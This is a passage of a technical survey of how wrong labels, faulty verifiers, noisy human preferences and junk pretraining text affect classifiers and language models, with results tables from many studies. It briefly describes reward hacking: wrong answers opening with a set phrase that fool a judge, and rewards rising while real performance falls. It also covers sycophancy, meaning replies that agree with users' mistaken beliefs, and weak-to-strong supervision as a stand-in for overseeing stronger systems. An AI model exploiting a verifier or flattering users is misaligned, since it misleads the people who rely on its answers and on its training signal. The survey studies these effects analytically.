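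To drop that assumption, Oyen and colleagues generated points in a plane from ten overlapping clouds, with 100 training points per class, and trained a small network with two hidden layers. Flipping the labels of points far from the true boundaries clearly lowered accuracy on clean labels, even when only 10% or 20% of all labels were wrong. For example, if 10% of a class is mislabelled and all the errors fall among the clearest 15% of its examples, two thirds of the labels in that region are wrong. If those wrong labels are all for the same class, the network learns a new boundary around the region. Menon and colleagues' condition excludes this case because it requires a flip rate below 50% at every point.

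People tend to mislabel ambiguous cases, which lie near the boundary between classes. Errors on clear cases come more often from a faulty process, such as a form that records one product under the wrong code. A test that only varies the rate of random label errors would miss both patterns.

### A pretrained network on the same noisy images

In an early study, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) compared networks with and without pretraining. They pretrained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR images whose labels they had randomised at 11 rates from 0 to 100%. They compared it with a network of the same design that started from random weights. They report the area under the curve of error against noise, which is the average error on clean test labels across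 the full range of noise rates.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for noise | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Estimated error rates, no clean labels | 25.5% | 15.7% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| Estimated error rates, 5% of labels known to be clean | 14.0% | 7.2% | 46.8% | 33.7% |
| Estimated error rates, 10% of labels known to be clean | 11.5% | 6.4% | 38.9% | 28.4% |

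Pretraining cut the average error by 45% on CIFAR-10 and by 29% on CIFAR-100. It also helped more than raising the share of trusted labels from 5% to 10%. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data, the average error on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%, so familiarity with the same kinds of object does not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, however, the correction method that works without clean labels made the pretrained network worse.

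The network that started from random weights made 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, while the pretrained one, without noise correction, made ten passes at 0.001. According to the theory of early learning, a short training run at a low learning rate protects against noise by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues show that longer training makes a network that starts from random weights worse on noisy labels, so it could not have caught up by training longer. They do not report how well it would have done if they had stopped training at its best point. Part of the gain from pretraining may therefore come from the shorter training it makes possible. Practitioners can still get the whole gain, since a pretrained network needs only a few passes to learn the task.

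### Fine-tuned language models

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned three pretrained language models on text with different kinds of error. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), Qwen2 has 0.5 billion and Llama-2 has 7 billion. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive or negative, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French, with 10,000 to 20,000 training examples each. To create wrong labels, they reversed the review's rating or substituted an unrelated answer or translation. To create typing errors, they changed a character in about 10% of the input words, and to create grammar errors, they swapped words such as "is" and "are". Each type of error affected 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples.

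The table shows the results at 40%. It gives accuracy for reviews, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for questions and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
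| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels did the most damage in every row, while typing and grammar errors mostly had little effect. This agrees with the experiments on wrong labels and wrong features that Angluin and Laird cited in 1988, but the errors compared here were not equally severe, since a reversed rating destroys the information in the label, while a review with a misspelling in every tenth word is still easy to read.

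The table is a poor guide to which model copes best with wrong labels, because its scores come from single runs and can vary widely between runs. Li and Sen repeated the Llama-2 review experiment at 40% wrong labels with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the examples. The model scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last far below the 50% that guessing would give. This variation may also explain why Llama-2 scored only 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong labels but 73.9 with 40%.

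Which labels are flipped also matters. GPT-2's 75.5% matches the result for flips that Li and Sen selected for their influence on the model. With randomly chosen flips it scored 82.3%, so about 40% of the drop in its score came from selecting influential flips.

The instability behind the worst results more likely comes from the training process, since the noisy data still contain enough information to learn from. By the rule of thumb for symmetric noise, 10,000 reviews with 40% of the ratings reversed at random carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, and a few hundred should be enough for a pretrained model to learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Longer training may contribute to the instability. GPT-2 made 30 passes through the translation data and lost almost two thirds of its score, while Qwen2 made three and lost 5%, but the two cases are not closely comparable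 because GPT-2 could barely translate in the first place.

Chat models learn from instructions paired with example answers, which are harder to classify as right or wrong than labels are. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, corrupted 25% to 100% of the answers in a set of 11,265 such pairs. They fine-tuned models from a group of 23, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 2,018 questions. Some corrupted answers belonged to a different question, and some were "counterfactual", meaning they followed the form of the request but contradicted its content. Others had their words or letters in reverse order.

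Accuracy fell gradually as more answers were mismatched, averaging about 80% with a quarter of them mismatched and reaching zero only when all of them were. Counterfactual answers were easier to learn, and accuracy fell to about 25% at high contamination. Theory suggests they are easier because every counterfactual example is evidence for the same rule, "contradict the request". Mismatched answers scatter over thousands of possibilities, so no particular wrong answer to a question gains much support.

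Larger models learned the counterfactual rule more readily, and Phi-4-mini, the best model on clean questions, lost the most accuracy. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". It is compatible with the greater robustness of large networks on MNIST, because a more capable model is better at finding patterns that many examples share. This ability helps when the errors have no shared pattern, but it hurts when they do because the model learns that pattern too.

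Reversed text had the largest effect. When a quarter of the training answers were spelled backwards, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the evaluation reversed the output back before scoring it. The models also wrote backwards nearly every time, far more often than if they had matched the one-quarter share in the training data. All these comparisons use the model as its developer released it as the baseline. Scaria and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on the clean version of the data, so some of each loss may come from the extra training rather than the corruption.

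### Noisy rows against fewer rows

Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between many doubtful labels and fewer good ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both approaches. The two Intel researchers fine-tuned Laya, a pretrained transformer with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a ticket, and returns a probability for each option. A large language model wrote all 2,818 training rows and the 1,065 test items. The researchers kept a row only if the same model, on a second pass, chose the intended answer without seeing it.

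Symmetric noise replaced labels with other options chosen at random. Confusable-pair noise always used the wrong option that cleanly trained versions of Laya assigned the highest probability, so login questions, for example, were labeled as password questions.

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy on clean test labels | Change in points | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
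| None | 86.9% | – | +6.6 |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% confusable pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |

Confusable-pair noise reduced performance more than twice as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. Suppose only two of twelve options, A and B, are plausible for a message. Under 20% symmetric noise, the difference between their recorded probabilities shrinks to 78% of its true size. If the errors instead swap A and B, it shrinks to 60%, so the model needs more examples to learn which option is more likely. If A's errors go to B but B's go to a third option, the model chooses A only when its true probability exceeds 57%, rather than 50%.

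The last column shows that noise also made Laya underconfident, as expected from the calibration arithmetic for symmetric noise. Laya's training procedure added to this because it adjusts the probabilities using held-back training rows, which also contained wrong labels.

To compare the effect of noise with that of having less data, Khan and Misri also trained on smaller clean subsets and worked out how many clean rows give the same accuracy as each noisy set.

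| Noisy training set | Accuracy | Clean rows with the same accuracy | Value of a noisy row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 rows, 20% symmetric | 79.7% | 481 | 34% of a clean row |
| 2,818 rows, 20% symmetric | 83.5% | 1,098 | 39% |
| 2,818 rows, 20% confusable pair | 79.4% | 455 | 16% |

The wrong rows actively reduced accuracy. Deleting all 548 from the full set would have left 2,270 correct rows, and Laya reached 87.0% with only 2,108 clean rows, so a perfect filter would have recovered essentially the whole loss. The measured values of noisy rows are also lower than theory suggests. If a row's value falls with the square of the gap between recorded probabilities, a row with 20% symmetric noise should be worth 49% of a clean one with three options and 61% with twelve. The discrepancy may not mean much, because the conversion relies on a fitted curve and a single run for each noisy set, and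 Khan and Misri treat only the order of magnitude as reliable.

They also estimated how many labels were wrong before they added any errors. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In about half of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the confusable partner, compared with the 27% expected if it had picked wrong options at random. Errors at that rate would lower the score by about 0.1 points if they were symmetric and by 1.3 points if they all swapped the correct answer for its confusable partner.

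All the rows are synthetic, and the same generator produced the training and test items, so accuracy measures agreement with one language model on messages in its own style. Human annotators make different mistakes, and real messages vary more. Each noise condition was run with only one seed. Four seeds agreed to within 0.1 points when trained on the full clean set, but two seeds differed by 2.3 points when trained on a fifth of the rows. The measured effect of 10% noise was zero, but a loss of up to 1.7 points is also compatible with the data. The confusable partners were chosen using the test items, so the measured loss from that kind of noise may be somewhat too high. Khan and Misri also did not test a fixed partner chosen at random, so the effect of concentrating the errors on one option cannot be separated from the effect of choosing a confusable one.

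### Wrong labels in the prompt

Wrong labels can also appear in the examples given in a language model's prompt. The model cannot memorise them over repeated passes, but it may still follow them.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the examples in prompts with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 language models, including GPT-3, hardly fell. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to identify what kind of text and which answers to expect, and to rely on knowledge from pretraining to match texts to answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently. Small models largely ignored the reversal, whereas large ones tended to adopt it and gave wrong answers. As with counterfactual training answers, the more capable models were more sensitive to errors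 that follow a rule.

Training small transformers from scratch removes the influence of prior knowledge. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on prompts in which every label was a weighted sum of 20 random features, with new weights in each prompt. They then added random errors to the labels. Performance stayed close to its noise-free level for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.45, only about a tenth of the correct labels' standard deviation of about 4.5. The transformers did worse than simple baselines when the errors were proportional to the label or were occasional large spikes.

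Models trained on noisy prompts did better when the test prompts were very noisy, and the larger ones lost little accuracy on clean prompts. The smallest model lost more, so it seems to have lacked the capacity to handle both kinds of prompt. The gain from training on noise supports the suggestion that TabPFN benefits from the randomness in its artificial training tables.

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, worked out what a very simple transformer computes when it classifies from examples. In each layer, every example moves towards the others in proportion to how similar their features are and whether their labels agree. Its features and its label both change:

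new features = old features + a × (weighted average of the examples' features)
new label = old label + b × (weighted average of the examples' labels)

The new case moves in the same way, accumulating evidence for a class across layers. A mislabelled example surrounded by correct ones should therefore lose influence, much as it does in a vote among many neighbours, but examples in a cluster that share the same wrong label would reinforce one another. Lutz and colleagues report that the same structure reappeared when they trained transformers on prompts with label noise. Their models have only the attention component of a language model, so the rule is at most a guide to what larger models do.

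### A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied wrong labels produced by another model. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. The small model stands in for human supervisors who may one day have to judge the work of more capable systems. Its errors are systematic because it makes the same mistake on similar inputs.

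Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy of the strong model on weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

If the weak model scores 70%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on weak ones, the recovered share of the gap is half. A strong model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would recover nothing. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap. With an extra loss term that rewarded confident predictions even when they contradicted the weak label, it recovered close to 80%. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

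Systematic errors should be easy for a large network to learn, so it is surprising that GPT-4 did not copy more of them. Pretraining had probably already given it a good representation of the correct answer. Such a model needs to change less to match the weak labels where they are right than to imitate the small model's particular errors. Burns and colleagues point out that this advantage may not last. The pretraining text contained much human work on similar tasks, which would not exist for tasks beyond human ability, and future models may be better at imitating their supervisors' errors. Larger models learned counterfactual answers easily, which gives some support to the second concern.

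### Pretraining at a fixed data size and noise type

How much pretraining helps depends on what an experiment holds constant. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same images, errors and network design for both models but trained them for different lengths of time. Khan and Misri trained Laya and a simpler classifier, a logistic regression on word and letter sequences, on the same rows and wrong labels. With clean labels the two scored almost the same, at 85.9% and 86.9%, so the effects of noise can be compared from similar starting points.

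| Wrong labels | Points lost by Laya | Points lost by the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% symmetric | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20% confusable pair | 7.4 | 10.1 |

Laya lost about half as much under symmetric noise but nearly three quarters as much under confusable-pair noise. This is consistent with pretraining mainly helping a model ignore scattered errors. But the models compared differ in architecture as well as pretraining, and the logistic regression had a fairly weak penalty on its weights, which tends to make linear models sensitive to noise. Laya also made only four passes through the data, so early stopping may have protected it. Khan and Misri did not measure how many of the wrong labels Laya had memorised.

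Pretrained features do not guarantee the advantage either, since Wang and Zhang's linear classifier on frozen features kept most of its accuracy only with a stronger weight penalty or fewer directions. Feature quality and limits on how far training can go are separate sources of tolerance. To measure them separately, an experiment would have to train the same architecture from pretrained and from random weights on the same noisy examples, and stop each run when it performs best on the same small set of clean labels. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

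The evidence is weaker still for the errors that real annotators make. Li and Sen cite a 2022 study by Dawei Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, performed well with injected random errors but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. Khan and Misri cite a similar result for finding names in text, where errors by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

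## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

A model fine-tuned on a wrong answer learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a verifier determines which ones earn a reward. The verifier may be a set of unit tests for code, or a program that compares the final result with a reference answer. The verifier can score an answer incorrectly, and the reference answer can be wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much harm these errors do.

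Most of them train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to each question, often 16, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the question has no effect.

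### What random verifier errors do

Let r be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. One formula covers both cases:

expected noisy reward = a + (1 − a − b)r.

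*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation, which has the same form as the one for flipped labels in classification. The constant a raises the expected reward of every answer equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. The factor 1 − a − b shrinks the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of 0.7. When a + b is below 1, correct answers still earn more on average. At exactly 1 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and above 1 wrong answers earn more.

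When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, verifier errors reduce the advantage of correct answers over wrong ones more on some questions than on others. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage averages (1 − a − b)/σ, where a and b are the verifier's rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If both error rates are 20%, the advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.2 on a question the model solves half the time, and from 3.3 to 1.4 on one it solves 10% of the time. Of 100 answers to the harder question, the verifier accepts 8 correct ones and 18 wrong ones.

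Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not the final result, provided that a + b is below 1. They estimate that a factor of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative.

Doubling the steps is probably optimistic, because the analysis follows the average update and leaves out most of the random variation around it. Under the inverse-square rule for symmetric label noise, a factor of 0.5 requires about four times as many examples. The average-update analysis also implies that the delay from false negatives grows during training. Late in training, cutting the remaining error tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps without false negatives and ten times as many with them. On a fixed training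 budget, this delay may appear as lower final accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of most wrong ones, but always accepts a wrong answer that begins with a certain phrase. If the phrase is rare, the measured false-positive rate is close to 5%. But these wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, so training makes them more common and the false-positive rate rises.

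Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. They also cite a rule-based checker for mathematics where over 38% of the rejected answers were correct. The checker often rejected these because they had an unexpected format, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

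In the paper's experiments, a small language model used as the judge was a worse source of rewards than a rule-based checker. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
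| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |

Meta's Llama ended up less accurate than before training. Cai and colleagues also simulated a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Training with this verifier lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The expected rewards do not explain this fall, because even in the worse format the verifier accepted 55% of correct answers, compared with 20% of wrong ones. Evidently, a positive factor does not guarantee improvement in a finite training run.

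A correction based on the false-negative rate raised the result to 31.9%. It weights accepted answers by b and rejected ones by b − 1, which is the same as subtracting a constant from the noisy reward. This does not change the average direction of the update, so the gain probably comes from replacing GRPO's own centring and scaling.

### Errors drawn afresh and errors that persist

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) provides the most careful evidence for tolerance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others with correct tests. In the main experiment, each group of answers had a given probability of having all its test results reversed. Late in training, the average reward on the 90 problems was 89.0% without errors, 88.4% at a 20% error rate, 87.0% at 30%, 80.6% at 40% and 35.5% at 50%.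 With only three to six runs per rate, the 95% interval for the difference between a 20% error rate and no errors extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It negates every advantage, so at a 20% error rate the update points the right way on 80% of visits and exactly the wrong way on 20%, leaving a net signal of 60%. Errors that affect answers separately also scramble the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at a 10% error rate, using each run's best average reward.

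| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All tests for all answers in the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test for all answers in the group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests for one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Each test result separately | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Most results for training with reward errors come from one or two runs, but in both models the errors shared by the group did less harm. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem was visited. The reported settings imply about 33 visits to each problem, so at a 20% error rate almost no problem has reversed rewards on most of its visits.

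The same team replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, rewards kept rising while performance on the real tests declined. That pattern fits judge errors that depend on the answer, though each judge had only one run.

A wrong reference answer is used every time training returns to the question. The verifier then rejects every correct answer, so b is 1 for that question. If the model never produces the wrong reference answer, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the reference matches one of the model's common mistakes, training reinforces the mistake.

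Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this harmful case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by replacing the reference answers to some of their 2,048 questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most of the models stayed close to their noise-free results with up to 30% of references wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving even at 70%, while Llama models did worse from 50%. Qwen models also did worse from 50% on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, so their tolerance of wrong references does not extend to all types of problem.

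Even at 70% corruption, about 614 of the questions have correct reference answers, and far fewer may be enough to train Qwen. Trained on only eight correctly labelled questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before its training reward levelled off. Training on 2,048 questions had produced roughly the same gain by that step.

Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of the share of wrong references, so it fitted wrong answers as readily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues then pretrained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with reasoning. After both steps, the model improved even when 70% of references were wrong. With the fine-tuning alone, it made no meaningful gain under noisy rewards. This is stronger evidence for the role of pretraining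 than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways.

### Spurious rewards and what pretraining left behind

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute. Training with correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by about 29 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong reference raised it by 24, and rewarding answers at random by 21. The wrong-reference and random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

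A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must come from abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and that it is more accurate when it writes code. Training raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. They attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update may change a token's probability. Clipping can favour behaviour that is already common. Plesner and colleagues confirm algebraically that, with clipping, the average update can be nonzero even when half of the groups have reversed rewards.

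Some of the gain may come from recalling memorized problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text exactly for more than half of them, compared with about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

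In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang's (2026) central argument concerns a different kind of contamination, the presence of correct answers among the wrong references used by Shao and colleagues. Those references were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. They then rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 models and by hand, removed 16.4% of it, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong references.

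Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set scored lower than the same model trained on correct references, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition problems and 8.5 on the AMC ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that it learned little from the wrong references beyond the expected format. With several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

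The correct answers hidden in the earlier set explain only part of the original result. Removing them widened the gap to clean training on MATH-500 from about 5 points to 9, but random rewards produced a large gain without any reference answers.

### Which disagreements remain

Much of the dispute comes from the choice of noise. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen, while Zhu and Kang found that training on random reference answers left it 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. When the reference is a random number, the model earns a reward only if its answer happens to match it. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is about +3.9, so GRPO strongly reinforces a lucky guess. This may explain the drop, but Zhu and Kang did not test it.

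The studies also differ in what they measure. Rahman and colleagues mainly tested whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it falls short of one trained on clean data. A model can gain 20 points and still score 5 points below the cleanly trained one. At low error rates, the measured losses are compatible. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong, and the interval from Plesner and colleagues at the same error rate includes losses of up to 3.0 points.

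It is less clear whether a better algorithm can make up for the errors. Cai and colleagues report large gains from their corrections. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections and four other variants of GRPO with half of the references wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The noise again explains part of the difference between these results, because the correction assumes the same error rates for every question. But the correction also worked for Cai and colleagues under noise that violated this assumption.

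Human errors are the most relevant to practice, and the evidence suggests that models tolerate them poorly. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Even the largest model did worse, but the error rate was far higher than most of those in the studies that found tolerance. None of these experiments compared errors that stay fixed with errors redrawn each time a question is revisited, while keeping the model, questions and error rate the same. That comparison would show how much of the apparent tolerance comes from errors averaging out.

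### Errors in human preferences

For tasks such as writing a helpful reply, no program can check the answer, so developers ask people which of two replies is better and usually train a reward model on the choices. The reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

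People often disagree about these choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently, that would correspond to a flip rate of about 16%. But some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, and annotators who share a bias agree on the wrong choice.

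Randomly flipping people's choices shrinks the differences between reward scores, and the largest differences shrink the most. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply X 98% of the time, and prefer A to B and B to Y 80% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, Y is better than X and would win about 75% of direct comparisons. If 20% of all choices are flipped, the recorded rates fall to 79% for A over X and 68% for both A over B and B over Y. A reward model fitted to these rates scores X slightly above Y, however many choices it is trained on. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the scores keep the correct order. The effect of random errors therefore depends on which replies annotators compare.

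Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the logistic loss to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. As in boosting with that loss, mislabelled pairs gain influence as the model improves, up to a limit.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects the training loss for a known rate of flipped preference labels. Its guarantee implies that noise increases the amount of data needed by the same inverse-square factor as symmetric noise does in classification. Measured drops in performance from small amounts of noise can be much larger than this suggests. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found that increasing noise by 10 percentage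 points could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

Correcting for randomly flipped labels does not remove a bias that annotators share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written replies that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over correct ones. A reward model can learn that preference as a general rule, and reinforcement learning then makes such replies more common.

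## Low-quality text in pretraining data

Developers pretrain a language model on text mostly from the web before they fine-tune it or reward its answers. Pretraining needs no annotators because the label at each position in a document is the next token, which the model learns to predict from the tokens before it. Much of the text is poor. Web crawls pick up decoding errors, strings of random characters, spam, and templated pages that list hotels or bank branches. Developers normally filter most of this out, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results on how much harm it would do if left in.

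### Why recognisable junk does little harm

The training loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 80% of documents are ordinary text and 20% are tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The best prediction at any point is a weighted average,

p(next token) = P(text) × p_text(next token) + P(junk) × p_junk(next token),

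where P(text) and P(junk) are the probabilities, given the tokens so far, that the document is ordinary or random.

At the start of a document, the weights are 0.8 for ordinary text and 0.2 for junk. If the actual next token has a probability of 5% under a good model of ordinary text and 1/50,000 in junk, it is 2,500 times as likely in ordinary text. One such token raises the odds of ordinary text from 4:1 to 10,000:1, and the junk then has almost no effect on later predictions. The weighted average always gives an ordinary document at least 0.8 times the probability that a model of clean text would, so the junk adds at most −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss summed over the document. In a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0002 per token, compared with a typical loss of about 3.

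Flipped labels are harder for a model to handle than random text. A mislabelled photograph of a cat looks like any other photograph of a cat, so the model has to average the wrong labels with the right ones. Random text differs from ordinary text in its context as well as in its next token, so a model can learn a separate rule for it. This works only if each document is entirely ordinary text or entirely random text, and if the model has enough capacity and training to learn both rules.

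In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a filtered collection of about 8 billion tokens, adding random tokens to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They put the noise in one block at the end of the training file, so nearly every sequence of 1,024 tokens was all text or all noise. Loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. In a larger model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 training steps.

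A 1% increase is about 0.03, still far more than 0.0002. Most of the difference seems to come from the training time the junk takes up. Ru and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they compared models after the same number of steps on clean text. We can estimate how much of the difference training time accounts for by using measurements from Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, after replacing some sequences with random tokens.

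| Sequences replaced | Loss on clean text after 10,000 steps | Loss on clean text after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

A model trained with half of its sequences replaced by noise sees as much ordinary text in 20,000 steps as a model trained on clean data sees in 10,000. After those runs, the noisy model's loss was 3.656 and the clean model's was 3.627, a difference of 0.029. When both were trained for 10,000 steps, the difference was 0.191. So about 85% of the harm came from training on less ordinary text, although the 10,000-step and 20,000-step runs also used different learning-rate schedules.

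The theoretical argument of Ru and colleagues treats learning the noise as a trade. Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the next token of clean text, and p_n the typical probability it gives to the next token of noise. Suppose the model can raise p_n by ε/k if it lowers p_c by a small amount ε. When a share α of the data is noise, this trade reduces the total loss only if

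α / (k p_n) > (1 − α) / p_c.

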